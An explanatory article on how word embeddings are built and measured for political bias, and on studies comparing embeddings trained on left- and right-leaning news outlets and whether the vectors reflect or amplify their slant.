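# Political bias in word embeddings: do they reflect or amplify the media they are trained on?

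## What word embeddings are, and what "reflect" and "amplify" mean

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A computer calculates the numbers from a large body of text, the source corpus, based on which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "senator" is close to "congressman" and far from "teaspoon". Search engines and text classifiers use these vectors to approximate word meaning with little computation, and social scientists use them to study the texts themselves.

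Word embeddings are learned from the words that surround each word, so they pick up political slant as well as meaning. If one newspaper mostly uses "immigration" near words for crime, and another uses it near words for work and family, embeddings trained separately on the two papers will place "immigration" near different words. It is harder to say whether the vectors only copy the slant of their source corpus or add to it, and the answer depends a good deal on what is measured and what it is compared with.

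### From counts to vectors

Linguists of the 1950s such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours. The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give these counts from Wikipedia of how often three words have "computer", "pie" or "data" nearby:

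| Word | near "computer" | near "pie" | near "data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| information | 3,325 | 5 | 3,982 |
| cherry | 2 | 442 | 8 |
| digital | 1,670 | 5 | 1,683 |

Each row is already a vector. The usual way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v||w|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two rows. This is divided by the lengths of the vectors because frequent words have larger counts and would otherwise look similar to everything. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. "Information" and "digital" score 0.996, even though the counts for "information" are about twice as large as those for "digital". "Information" and "cherry" score 0.018.

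Raw counts have a weakness, which is that "the" occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by asking how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Suppose "immigrant" fills one word position in 1,000 and "illegal" one in 500. By chance alone, they would appear together in 2 of every million word pairs. If the corpus has 16 such pairs per million, the ratio is 8 and the PMI, its base-2 logarithm, is 3. A PMI of zero would mean the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative value would mean less often. Negative values are hard to trust. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out that if two words each make up a millionth of the text, one would have to judge whether their joint probability falls below one in a trillion. Many researchers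 therefore set negative values to zero. The lecture notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) give a second reason, which is that two words that never appear together in a corpus are not necessarily opposites.

A full table of this kind has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most of its cells are zero. Modern embeddings compress it to between 50 and 1,000 numbers per word, none of which has a clear meaning of its own. The compression also brings together words that never appear near each other. In an example from *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, "grape" and "vineyard" end up close because both occur near "wine" and "harvest". Linguists call it first-order co-occurrence when two words appear near each other, and second-order co-occurrence when they share neighbours. So a party's name can be close to "corrupt" in an embedding even if no article uses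 the two together, as long as both often appear near "scandal" and "indictment".

### Skip-gram and GloVe

Two methods produced most of the embeddings in the political studies. Skip-gram with negative sampling, part of a software package called word2vec, never builds the table at all. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, presented this version of it at Google. Take the sentence "voters blame illegal immigration for crime", with "immigration" as the target and a window of two words on each side. The neighbours "blame", "illegal", "for" and "crime" are positive examples. For each of them the program draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, say "teaspoon" and "orbit", as negative examples. It then nudges the vectors so as to reduce this loss:

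$$L=-\Big[\log\sigma(c_{pos}\cdot w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-c_{neg_i}\cdot w)\Big]$$

Here *w* is the vector of the target, *c* the vector of a real or random neighbour, *k* the number of random words per real one, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes 0.88). Each step moves "immigration" a little towards "illegal" and away from "teaspoon". All vectors start at random positions, and after millions of steps words with similar neighbours end up close together. Mikolov and colleagues found that a *k* of 5 to 20 is useful for small corpora and that 2 to 5 is enough for large ones.

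GloVe starts from the totals. The program first counts, over the whole corpus, how often each word *j* occurs near each word *i*, and then looks for vectors whose products reproduce the logarithms of those counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivated this with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, while for "water" and "fashion" the ratio was close to 1. The ratios separate the two words where the raw probabilities do not. The loss is

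$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,(w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij})^2$$

where *X* is the count, *w* and *u* are the vectors of the word and its neighbour, *b* and *c* are corrections for how common each word is, and *f* is a weight that keeps rare pairs from counting too much.

Skip-gram and GloVe are more similar than they look. Pennington and colleagues showed that grouping identical word pairs turns the skip-gram objective into a sum over co-occurrence counts, which GloVe also uses. But both methods are designed to depart from the raw counts. Skip-gram users usually delete many occurrences of common words before training. At a typical setting, a word that makes up 0.1% of the text loses 90% of its occurrences. GloVe gives a pair that occurs 10 times a weight of about 0.18, compared with 1 for a pair that occurs 100 times or more. A mismatch between the vectors and the raw counts therefore doesn't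 by itself prove that the embedding amplifies bias.

Window size also affects which words end up close together. In one experiment that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools with a window of two words, and "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" with a window of five. Similarly, a narrow window should put "Republican" next to "Democrat", since the two fill the same slot in a sentence, and a wide one should put it nearer to the topics Republicans were in the news for.

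### Static, contextual and whole-text embeddings

Word2vec, GloVe and FastText make static embeddings, which give each word a single vector wherever it occurs. FastText builds that vector from vectors for fragments of the word's spelling, so it can also handle words that were not in its training data. In a static embedding, "party" has the same vector whether it means a political organisation or a birthday celebration. Contextual embeddings, which came into wide use with the language model BERT, solve this problem by computing a new vector for each occurrence from the sentence around it. A text embedding model turns an entire sentence or document into one vector, so that a search engine can compare a query with millions of documents by cosine similarity.

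In 2026, most practical applications use contextual or whole-text embeddings. Large language models compute contextual vectors internally, and text embedding models find the passages that a chatbot uses to answer. Static embeddings now serve as an introduction to the subject. In the August 2026 release of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still teach embeddings before neural networks and transformers, and cover BERT-family models and retrieval in later chapters.

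Researchers who study media slant have kept using static embeddings because they can train one from scratch on only the text under study. Training is also fast. Mikolov and colleagues reported that one machine could process more than 100 billion words in a day, and a beginners' tutorial from GESIS, a German social-science institute, allows about 15 minutes for training a small embedding and testing it for associations. *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* trained separate models on 47 American news outlets. A ready-made contextual model has whatever slant it learned from its own training text, and separating that from the newspaper's slant takes extra work. Some researchers do this work, as in *Same Words, Different Meanings* (2023), which used vectors from language models to measure how differently CNN and Fox News use the same word.

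What counts as a good embedding depends on its purpose. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, an article on the use of embeddings in communication research, distinguishes two purposes. Engineers who test a ready-made embedding for bias usually want to remove it. Researchers who train an embedding on a newspaper want it to keep the newspaper's bias at its actual strength, because they use the vectors to measure that bias. Amplification would be a hazard for the engineers and a measurement error for the researchers.

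### Two ways to measure slant

Both basic measures come from work on gender and ethnic stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found a gender direction in vectors trained on Google News. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used GloVe vectors to reproduce a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people.

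The first measure is projection on a political axis. Subtract the vector of a word for one side from the vector of a word for the other, and the result is a direction, *a*. The score of any third word *w* is its cosine with that direction:

$$\text{score}(w)=\cos(w,a),\qquad a=v_{\text{republican}}-v_{\text{democrat}}$$

Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, with "republican" at (4, 3) and "democrat" at (3, 4). Subtracting the second from the first gives the axis (1, −1). If "taxpayer" is at (3, 1), it scores 2/(√10·√2), or 0.45, on the Republican side. "Climate" at (1, 2) scores −0.32, on the Democratic side, and "weather" at (2, 2) scores zero. In practice, researchers often combine several word pairs into one axis so that the oddities of any single pair matter less.

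The second measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), needs no axis. It takes two sets of target words, *S* and *T*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. Each target word *c* first gets a difference:

$$g(c)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(c,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(c,b)$$

The effect size, in the form that Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, give, is then

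$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{s\in S}\,g(s)-\text{mean}_{t\in T}\,g(t)}{\text{std-dev}_{c\in S\cup T}\,g(c)}$$

Suppose an embedding of a right-leaning newspaper yields these (again invented) cosines, with one attribute word on each side to keep things short:

| Target word | with "honest" | with "corrupt" | difference *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| republican | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| gop | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
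| democrat | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| dems | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The Republican words average 0.15 and the Democratic words −0.15, a gap of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.183, so *d* is 1.64. A permutation test then checks how easily chance could produce such a gap by reshuffling the words between the two target sets. Four words can be split into two pairs in six ways, and only the original split gives a gap this large, so the *p*-value is 1/6. That is too high to be convincing, and real tests use longer lists.

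If all four differences were divided by ten, *d* would still be 1.64, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor. WEAT therefore measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate. This matters for claims about amplification, because two embeddings with the same effect size can differ a great deal in how strong the association is. WEAT also has known flaws. For example, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports a proof that it systematically overestimates bias.

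### Why politics is harder than gender

English supplies gender pairs ready-made: "he" and "she", "mother" and "father", "waiter" and "waitress". Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020), in *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, went looking for the political equivalent in tweets from 576 accounts of American presidential candidates and members of Congress. They listed the words each party used most and matched them by hand into 28 pairs, of which 20 survived. (Six contained phrases, and two contained words missing from the tweets.)

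Some of the pairs are fairly clean, such as "republicans" and "democrats". Others are two names for one thing, where the choice of name is partisan: "invasion" against "immigration", "hoax" against "investigation". "Illegal" appears twice, once against "refugee" and once against "dreamer". The list also includes "red" and "blue", and "right" and "left", all of which have plenty of non-political uses. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that matching the words took knowledge of American politics, and that the list is specific to that debate at that time, not to English as a whole. Unlike "he" and "she", which would have worked just as well in 2010, "Trumpcare" would have meant nothing then.

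Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter*, add that political views lie on a continuous range with unclear extremes, so there is no true score to check a word's position against. Instead of using word pairs, their method reserves one number in each vector for politics and trains it on the party membership of the politicians who wrote the tweets. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze also avoided word lists, and used the pattern of ties in social networks to find an ideological subspace in contextual embeddings of online discussions. Party labels and social ties are also imperfect proxies for ideology, so both methods largely replace one imperfect measure with another. A single left-right axis may also not be enough. Gordon and colleagues suggest a second axis from authoritarian to libertarian, and note that English has no words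 that are libertarian by definition either.

Most people can agree that "nurse" ought to sit halfway between "he" and "she", because nothing in the definition of a nurse involves gender. Nobody has a comparable answer for where "immigration" or "abortion" should sit on a political axis. Zero on that axis is only the point where the words chosen to define it balance. In the example above, "weather" scored zero on the axis from "democrat" to "republican". If the axis instead runs from "liberal" at (3, 4) to "conservative" at (4, 1), "weather" moves to −0.45 and "taxpayer" drops from 0.45 to exactly zero, even though the text is the same. Such a shift is easy to produce with two numbers per word, and averaging over many word pairs should reduce it, but a score near zero still does not show that a word is neutral. Comparisons are more reliable than absolute positions, for instance when the same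 word is measured on the same axis in two newspapers.

### What "amplify" can mean

An embedding reflects its source corpus when an association is as strong in the vectors as in the text. Writers on embeddings use "amplify" less consistently, for at least three different comparisons.

One way to test for amplification is to compare the vectors with the word counts in the corpus. If a newspaper uses "corrupt" somewhat more often around Democrats than around Republicans, the vectors amplify the slant when they separate the parties by more than the text does. The result can depend on which counts are used. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual. Raw counts therefore associate "nurse" with "male", but the embedding puts it nearer to "female" because it draws on all the neighbours that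 "nurse" shares with other words. One could call that a distortion of the corpus or a better reading of it. Political text surely follows the same pattern: a paper might write "moderate Republican" more often than "conservative Republican" because its readers assume that Republicans are conservative. A fair test also needs a common scale, since cosines and counts are in different units, and the formula that links PMI to the vectors provides one.

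People also compare a system's output with the data it learned from. Suppose 55 of every 100 training articles about some politician are hostile. A classifier with no other information will be right most often if it labels every article about that politician hostile, so 55% in the data becomes 100% in the output. Ranking can also amplify a small difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students at a university, where two web pages differ only in the names "Mary" and "John". An embedding that places "John" slightly closer to computing terms puts John's page above Mary's. In such cases the vectors may match their corpus perfectly. The amplification comes from the rule that turns scores into decisions, and correcting the vectors is only one of several ways to deal with it.

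The last comparison is between a model and an earlier one whose output it was trained on. Static embeddings do not generate text, so this applies to them only indirectly, when text from a language model ends up in the corpus for a later embedding. Small effects could then compound. A slant that grew by 10% each round would be 61% stronger after five rounds, and one that shrank by 10% each round would fall to about 59% of its original strength. Evidence that a single model amplifies its data is not enough to show whether a slant would grow or shrink over several rounds, because the later corpus will usually mix machine-written text with new human writing.

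Jurafsky and Martin write that embeddings do more than reflect the statistics of their input and "also amplify bias". They cite, among other support, a 2017 paper by Jieyu Zhao and others. Brunet and colleagues describe that paper as a study of models that label objects and actions in images and make predictions more gender-biased than their training data. This evidence about a system's output has little bearing on whether word vectors exaggerate the counts in a corpus.

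The same sentence in the textbook also says that the biases are exaggerated compared with actual employment statistics. This raises a fourth question, which is whether the media exaggerate real-world patterns. If a newspaper links immigrants to crime far more often than police figures warrant, and the vectors reproduce the newspaper's proportions exactly, the exaggeration comes from the newspaper and the embedding has not amplified it.

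## Embeddings trained on news outlets

The simplest way to test whether embeddings reflect the politics of the media is to train a separate embedding on each outlet, using the same method, and compare the results. If the vectors from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differ consistently, and in the direction their readers would expect, the difference has to come from the text.

For *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* (2022), David Rozado and Musa al-Gharbi gathered 27 million news and opinion articles published by 47 American outlets from 1975 to 2019. They trained a word2vec model for each outlet in each five-year period for which they found enough text. Their main results come from 2015 to 2019, which supplied more than 10 million of the articles.

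### Calculating an outlet's score

Before training, Rozado and al-Gharbi lowercased the text and removed punctuation, digits and 330 very common words. They used continuous bag of words, a version of word2vec that reverses skip-gram by predicting a word from the average of its neighbours, here up to ten on each side. This gave them 300 numbers for each word in an outlet's vocabulary.

They then drew six political axes in every model:

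| Axis | Right-wing end | Left-wing end |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | "conservative", "right-winger" and similar words | "liberal", "left-winger" and similar words |
| Party | "Republican", "Republican Party" | "Democrat", "Democratic Party" |
| Presidents | Republican presidents since the Second World War | Democratic presidents since then |
| Journalists | 35 names, such as Sean Hannity | 35 names, such as Rachel Maddow |
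| Senators | Republicans in the Senate in March 2020 | Democrats in the Senate in March 2020 |
| Public figures | influential conservatives, from a newspaper's list | influential liberals, from the same newspaper |

Each axis *a* is the average vector of the left-wing end minus the average vector of the right-wing end. The other ingredient is a list of 526 words for personality traits, each with a label ℓ of +1 (positive) or −1 (negative). Every trait word *s* gets a cosine with the axis, and the outlet's score is the correlation between the cosines and the labels:

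$$r=\text{corr}\big(\ell(s),\,\cos(v_s,a)\big)$$

Suppose that in an embedding trained on one newspaper, "honest" has a cosine of 0.10 with the axis, "generous" 0.06, "corrupt" −0.02 and "cruel" −0.06. The positive words lie further towards the left-wing end, so *r* is positive, at 0.95. A newspaper with the opposite politics would have a negative *r*, and an *r* of zero would mean that neither side is associated more with positive or negative words.

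Adding the same constant to every cosine doesn't change the correlation. If all four cosines were 0.2 higher, perhaps because the paper writes about Democrats in more personal terms, *r* would still be 0.95, which is sensible here. But *r* would also be 0.95 if all four cosines were ten times smaller, so, like WEAT, it doesn't measure how large the cosines are.

Rozado and al-Gharbi tried 19 word lists and kept the one whose scores agreed slightly better than the rest with human ratings of the outlets. Choosing a measure by how well it agrees with what it is meant to predict usually exaggerates the agreement, but the other 18 lists gave similar results. They also checked that a model trained on a single newspaper contains meaningful information. In vectors from the *New York Times*, professions with many women lay nearer the female end of a gender axis, and senators' names fell on the correct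 side of a party axis. Positive traits tended to lie closer to "health" and negative traits closer to "disease". Even on this axis the correlation was only moderate, so there is little reason to expect a political axis to separate positive and negative words cleanly.

### Left, centre and right

Embeddings trained on left-leaning outlets tended to associate positive words with liberals and Democrats and negative words with conservatives and Republicans. For right-leaning outlets, the pattern was reversed. Outlets that people rate as centrist had weaker associations, but these more often had the same direction as those of the left-leaning outlets.

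The scores correlated at more than 0.7 with ratings from AllSides, an organisation that places news outlets on a scale from left to right. A correlation of 0.7 means that the ratings account for about half of the variation in the scores. The agreement was substantial on all six axes, which is perhaps more convincing. An outlet's unusual use of the word "liberal" might explain a result on the ideology axis, but not one based on the names of senators.

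Some raters may be judging an outlet's reputation rather than its content. In an experiment that Rozado and al-Gharbi cite, people judged the political bias of the same news content differently depending on whether it was labeled CNN or Fox. Such errors in the ratings would be more likely to lower the correlation than to create it, because a word2vec model has no access to reputations.

The label "negative" is also broad enough to include words for suffering, so an outlet that often described liberals as victims would appear hostile to them. To distinguish hostility from descriptions of suffering, Rozado and al-Gharbi made an axis from each of 357 pairs of opposites, such as "selfish" and "unselfish", and looked for the axes most nearly parallel to the one from conservatives to liberals. In left-leaning outlets, the words at the conservative end included "dishonest", "hostile" and "unfit".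 In right-leaning outlets, the words at the liberal end included "incompetent", "crooked" and "evil". These are insults and accusations, and hardly any describe hardship.

When Rozado and al-Gharbi weighted the most popular outlets by monthly visitors, the average was left of zero on most axes, which would mean that left-leaning associations reach more people. None of the six axes was significant individually. A test that pooled all the measurements was significant (*p* = 0.002), but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treated 150 measurements as independent when they appear to be 25 outlets measured six times each. An embedding trained on a general mixture of web text weights outlets differently. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning outlets supplied between about 80% and 86% of the documents it could match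 to a partisan outlet in three large training collections.

### The trend since 1975

For the long-term analysis, Rozado and al-Gharbi kept only the three axes whose words were already common in the 1970s: ideology, party and presidents. Left-leaning outlets became more partisan on all three (*p* = 0.002, 0.002 and 0.023). Right-leaning outlets showed no significant trend on ideology or presidents, and a borderline one on party (*p* = 0.05).

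Right-leaning outlets may also have changed, but there is less data with which to detect a trend. Their usable archives begin in 1996, which leaves five periods instead of nine, and a trend across five points has to be very regular to be statistically significant. On the party axis, the test statistic for right-leaning outlets had an absolute value of 3.16 and was not significant, although it was larger than the 2.88 that was significant for left-leaning outlets on the presidents axis.

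The mix of outlets also changes over time. More outlets have articles online for recent years, and if the added ones are more partisan, the average will rise even if no individual outlet has become more partisan. Rozado and al-Gharbi therefore repeated the analysis with 11 popular outlets whose archives are complete since at least 2000. They still found mild evidence of polarisation in the left-leaning outlets, but the result for the right-leaning ones was inconclusive. A comparison of 2010–2014 with 2015–2019, periods with reasonable data for both sides, showed growing polarisation on both, again with stronger evidence on the left.

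*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used a large language model to rate 408,464 episodes of American television news. Partisanship increased on both sides, but Fox News was substantially more partisan than MSNBC or CNN, and tended to become more partisan whichever party was in power. This differs from Rozado and al-Gharbi's result but doesn't contradict it, because they analysed written articles and left out broadcasts unless the outlet published a transcript.

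Rozado and al-Gharbi offer two explanations for the trend on the left, which begins in the mid-1990s. Fox News arrived then and may have left the older outlets with a more liberal audience to please. Alternatively, Republican politicians may have moved further from the centre than Democrats did, and left-leaning papers described them accordingly. Word vectors can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict the same words near "Republican".

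### Quotation and endorsement

In embeddings trained on one prominent left-leaning outlet, "illegal" aligned strongly with the conservative end of the axis. The outlet may often have accused conservatives of breaking the law, or it may equally have reported repeatedly that conservatives were worried about illegal immigration. Rozado and al-Gharbi say they don't know which, and advise readers not to make too much of single words.

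The problem affects more than one word because the method discards information about who is speaking. Removing punctuation removes the quotation marks, so a senator calling an opponent corrupt looks the same as the newspaper doing so. Word order hardly matters either. For copyright reasons, Rozado and al-Gharbi released their articles with the words scrambled inside a sliding window of ten, and models trained on the scrambled text gave similar results. Such models cannot capture who accused whom. For example, "crooked" falls on the liberal side in right-leaning outlets, which may be partly due to Donald Trump's nickname for Hillary Clinton, a phrase that papers of every kind printed.

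An embedding that contains this association accurately reflects which words appear together in its source corpus, but it can be badly wrong as a measure of the newspaper's opinion. The same doubt applies to *Media bias and electoral discourse* (2025), which used word2vec on coverage of a Spanish election campaign and found that media tended to link certain candidates or parties with political extremism. Reporters may have chosen the label themselves, or they may have been quoting the parties' rivals.

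"Illegal" is also hard to interpret in *Frankly Speaking* (2026), which compares how the two parties in Congress talk about election integrity. It is the clearest example there of a word that appears too rarely in the text, so its vector can shift for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Frankly Speaking* also raises the possibility that the parties differ in topic rather than framing. If one party talks about illegal voting and the other about illegal campaign donations, their vectors for "illegal" will differ even if neither uses the word in a slanted way.

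### Agency copy and the missing neutral point

Newspapers publish some reports from agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters, which themselves scored slightly to the left. These reports pull the scores of right-leaning outlets towards the centre. If a third of the political articles on a conservative site come from an agency, the site's vectors blend its own slant with the agency's. Rozado and al-Gharbi give this as a reason not to infer that left-leaning outlets are more biased, even though their scores lie further from zero. Here too the embedding accurately reflects what the site published, but it does not isolate what the site's own journalists wrote.

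A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what score a fair newspaper would get. If one party has had three ministers convicted of fraud in a year and the other none, a newspaper that reports the convictions accurately will score far from zero, and a newspaper could reach zero by leaving them out. Rozado and al-Gharbi call the lack of a neutral reference a fundamental limitation of their work, and a larger corpus would not remove it.

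Older measures of media slant avoid this problem by using politicians as the reference. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes an index by Gentzkow and Shapiro that places 433 newspapers on a scale according to whether they use phrases typical of Republicans in Congress, such as "death tax", or of Democrats, such as "estate tax". The middle of that scale has a definite meaning, since a newspaper there uses language halfway between that of the two parties, but it shifts whenever the parties do.

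Another option is to use a supposedly neutral text for comparison. *Identifying Biases in Politically Biased Wikis through Word Embeddings* (Knoche et al., 2019) compares separate embeddings trained on Wikipedia, on Conservapedia, which describes itself as conservative, and on RationalWiki, which critics of Conservapedia founded in 2007 with a progressive outlook. Encyclopedias have an advantage over newspapers here because they cover many of the same subjects in a similar format. Using WEAT and a related test, Knoche and colleagues found the usual gender stereotypes in all three, so the source's political leaning affected only the strength of the bias, which was weakest in RationalWiki.

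Wikipedia is an imperfect neutral baseline, especially for politics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises research that found Wikipedia fairly neutral overall but less so in political articles, with a mild to moderate tendency to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. A conservative wiki would therefore look further from neutral when measured against Wikipedia than against an evenly balanced baseline.

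### Comparing two outlets word by word

An average over 526 trait words reveals little about which words a newspaper slants. In *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, Spinde and colleagues (2021) tried to identify such words by comparing individual words between the left-wing HuffPost and the right-wing Breitbart. They expected a neutral word to have similar vectors in both outlets and a biased word to have different ones, because the outlets would use it in different contexts.

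The vectors of two models can't be compared directly, because each training run starts from random positions. "Tax" might end up at (4, 3) in one model and at (−3, 4) in the other only because the whole second space is rotated by 90 degrees. Spinde and colleagues therefore first computed the linear mapping that best aligns one space with the other. Any remaining distance between a word's two vectors is a possible sign of slant.

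The difference between biased and unbiased words was not statistically significant. Spinde and colleagues still saw promise in the method because 31% of the words with the largest distances could induce bias, though the paper's conclusion gives the share as about 25%. Either percentage means little without knowing how many ordinary news words the same judges would consider potentially biased. Spinde and colleagues concluded that they needed a clearly larger dataset.

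In the comparison of the 47 outlets, chance errors in the vectors largely cancel out over hundreds of words, whereas a list of the most displaced single words tends to include the words with the largest errors. The training algorithm also matters. Spliethöver and colleagues (2022) tested how accurately different algorithms represent social bias in news in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*.

Bianchi, Nicoli and colleagues (2021), in *SWEAT*, chose a middle course between single words and a whole lexicon. Their measure, the Sliced Word Embedding Association Test, takes one topic and asks whether two corpora treat it differently. For each word *w* in a set *W* that describes the topic, it uses the same difference *g* as WEAT, with positive and negative words as the two attribute sets. It calculates *g* once in each corpus and adds up the gaps:

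$$\text{SWEAT}=\sum_{w\in W}\big[g_1(w)-g_2(w)\big]$$

The test is valid only if the positive and negative words mean the same thing in both corpora. Bianchi and colleagues therefore aligned the two spaces and kept a word only if its closest match in the other space was the same word, in both directions. They also dropped words with fewer than about 100 occurrences per million. This filtering probably makes the test more cautious, because it removes insults that only one side uses or that the two sides use differently.

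They applied the test to about 40,000 articles from two Italian newspapers, the centre-left *La Repubblica* and *Il Giornale*, which Silvio Berlusconi indirectly owned. The topic was Berlusconi, represented by 12 words that included his names, parties and television channels. *Il Giornale* was more positive about him, with an effect size of 1.33 (*p* = 0.004). The total gap across the 12 words was 0.795, or about 0.066 per word, which shows that a large effect size can come from small differences in cosine similarity.

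A test on Reddit forums is better evidence that the measure works than a newspaper that praises its owner, which is an easy case. Bianchi and colleagues compared a forum for expectant parents with one for people who don't want children, and the two differed significantly on words about parenting but not on words about capitalism. A forum of anarcho-capitalists and one about frugal living differed significantly on words about capitalism but not on words about parenting. This suggests that the measure doesn't simply find polarisation everywhere. But the outcome depends on the choice of topic words, and Bianchi and colleagues warn that a set of unrelated words can also produce a significant score.

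### Control groups in Slovenia

Caporusso, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Bias in Slovenian News Media*, sorted outlets by the politics of their readers instead of by expert ratings. They used a national survey to calculate the average self-reported leaning of each outlet's regular readers, then chose three outlets each for the left, the centre and the right. Readers' politics are a looser guide to an outlet's content than ratings of its articles.

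Caporusso and colleagues measured how closely each group of outlets associates migrants and LGBTQIA+ people with moral disgust, represented by 76 words such as "unclean" and "sinner". They started with one pretrained Slovenian word2vec model and continued its training separately on each group's articles from 2014 to 2020, so that the three resulting models stayed roughly aligned. Because Slovenian nouns have grammatical gender, they could measure the associations for men and women separately.

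Female migrants were closer to disgust in the right-wing model (a cosine of 0.167) than in the left-wing (0.116) or centrist (0.074) model, although the difference between right and left was not significant. The left-wing model had the highest values for male migrants and for gay and bisexual men, which intolerance in right-wing papers would not explain. This may be another case where embeddings do not distinguish reporting from endorsement, since a left-wing paper that often condemns the abuse of gay men will print the abuse close to the group's name.

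Caporusso and colleagues also measured two control groups, retirees and firefighters, about whom the outlets had no obvious reason to disagree. Of the 18 comparisons between models for migrants and LGBTQIA+ people, 7 were significant at the 5% level, and so were 7 of the 18 for retirees and firefighters. The general term for firefighters was 0.065 closer to disgust in the left model than in the centre model, a larger gap than all but one of those for migrants. Caporusso and colleagues concede that retirees were a poor choice because of prejudice against old people, but that hardly explains the results for firefighters. The finding about female migrants may be real, but these control results make it hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between the three models.

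In the same study, Caporusso and colleagues trained a classifier built on a Slovenian BERT-family model to label articles as left, centre or right. It was correct 88% of the time when the test articles came from the same outlets as the training articles. Accuracy fell to 46% on articles from outlets not in the training data, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the classifier's apparent skill came from recognising the style of particular outlets or journalists. An embedding trained on a single outlet must also contain that outlet's house style, so a difference between two newspapers' vectors is not necessarily political.

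### German newspapers on a scale from parliament

Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, avoided the problem of house style by deriving the political scale from politicians. They trained 13 transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's chatbots, to predict which of six German parties would agree with a statement. The training text came from speeches in the Bundestag, where stenographers record which parties applaud or heckle, and from the parties' official answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an online guide for voters. They then used the trained models to rate newspapers.

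Schneider and colleagues combined the six predictions into one number by arranging the parties on a semicircle. They put the Left Party at −90 degrees, the liberal FDP at zero and the far-right AfD at 90, and placed the other three according to how often the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers matched. They then combined the parties' directions, weighting each by its predicted agreement. For a sentence in favour of good daycare centres, all-day schools and flexible working, one model gave the FDP 0.45, the Greens 0.28, the Social Democrats 0.27 and the others very little. The combined direction was about −30 degrees, or −0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1.

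Schneider and colleagues then averaged the scores of all the political articles in each of 33 newspapers and compared the averages with ratings by 1,148 members of the public. The best model was off by 0.185 on average. Adjusting the parties' positions to fit the ratings reduced the error to 0.172, but they fitted and tested the adjustment on the same newspapers, so 0.185 is the fairer figure. Whether that error is small depends on how much the newspapers' ratings vary, because guessing "centre" for every paper would also do quite well if most of them were moderate.

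This is strong evidence that a newspaper's leaning is present in its text, and that a model can detect it without having learned any outlet's style. It is only indirect evidence about embeddings trained on newspapers, because the model learned the distinction between left and right from parliamentary speech. Quotation also remains a problem, since a model that has learned how AfD politicians speak will presumably also detect their language in a newspaper that quotes them to criticise them.

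### Direction and strength

Another recent comparison makes it less likely that differences between partisan embeddings are accidents of training. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained word2vec models on a liberal and a conservative corpus of 69 million words each. A little over half of the text was news, and the rest came from political podcasts and campaign emails. They matched the amount of text from each side in each period, removed duplicate articles and heavily reused passages, and trained each model three times from different random starts. In each model they measured how 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative, relate to one another, then subtracted the conservative result from the liberal one.

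They then made the same measurements inside eight large language models instructed to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. The differences between the two personas had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the two word2vec models. Two very different methods thus gave similar contrasts between liberal and conservative language, although the methods are not fully independent, because the large language models were probably trained on many of the same outlets.

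A high correlation between two sets of political differences reveals little about their relative size. For one of its language models, *Persona Perspectives* extracted the vectors in two ways, from the last position of the prompt and as an average over all positions. The two sets of liberal–conservative differences correlated at 0.95, but those from the averaged vectors were only about half as large.

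The studies of newspapers have the same limitation. If every trait word's cosine with the political axis doubled, an outlet's score in the study of 47 outlets would not change, and SWEAT's effect size is also unaffected by a uniform change in scale. The human ratings don't solve this, because they rank outlets from left to right without measuring how strongly any word should lean. Training a model on each outlet therefore shows that slant in the text carries over to the vectors, and usually shows its direction. Finding out whether the slant keeps its original strength requires comparing the vectors with the text itself.

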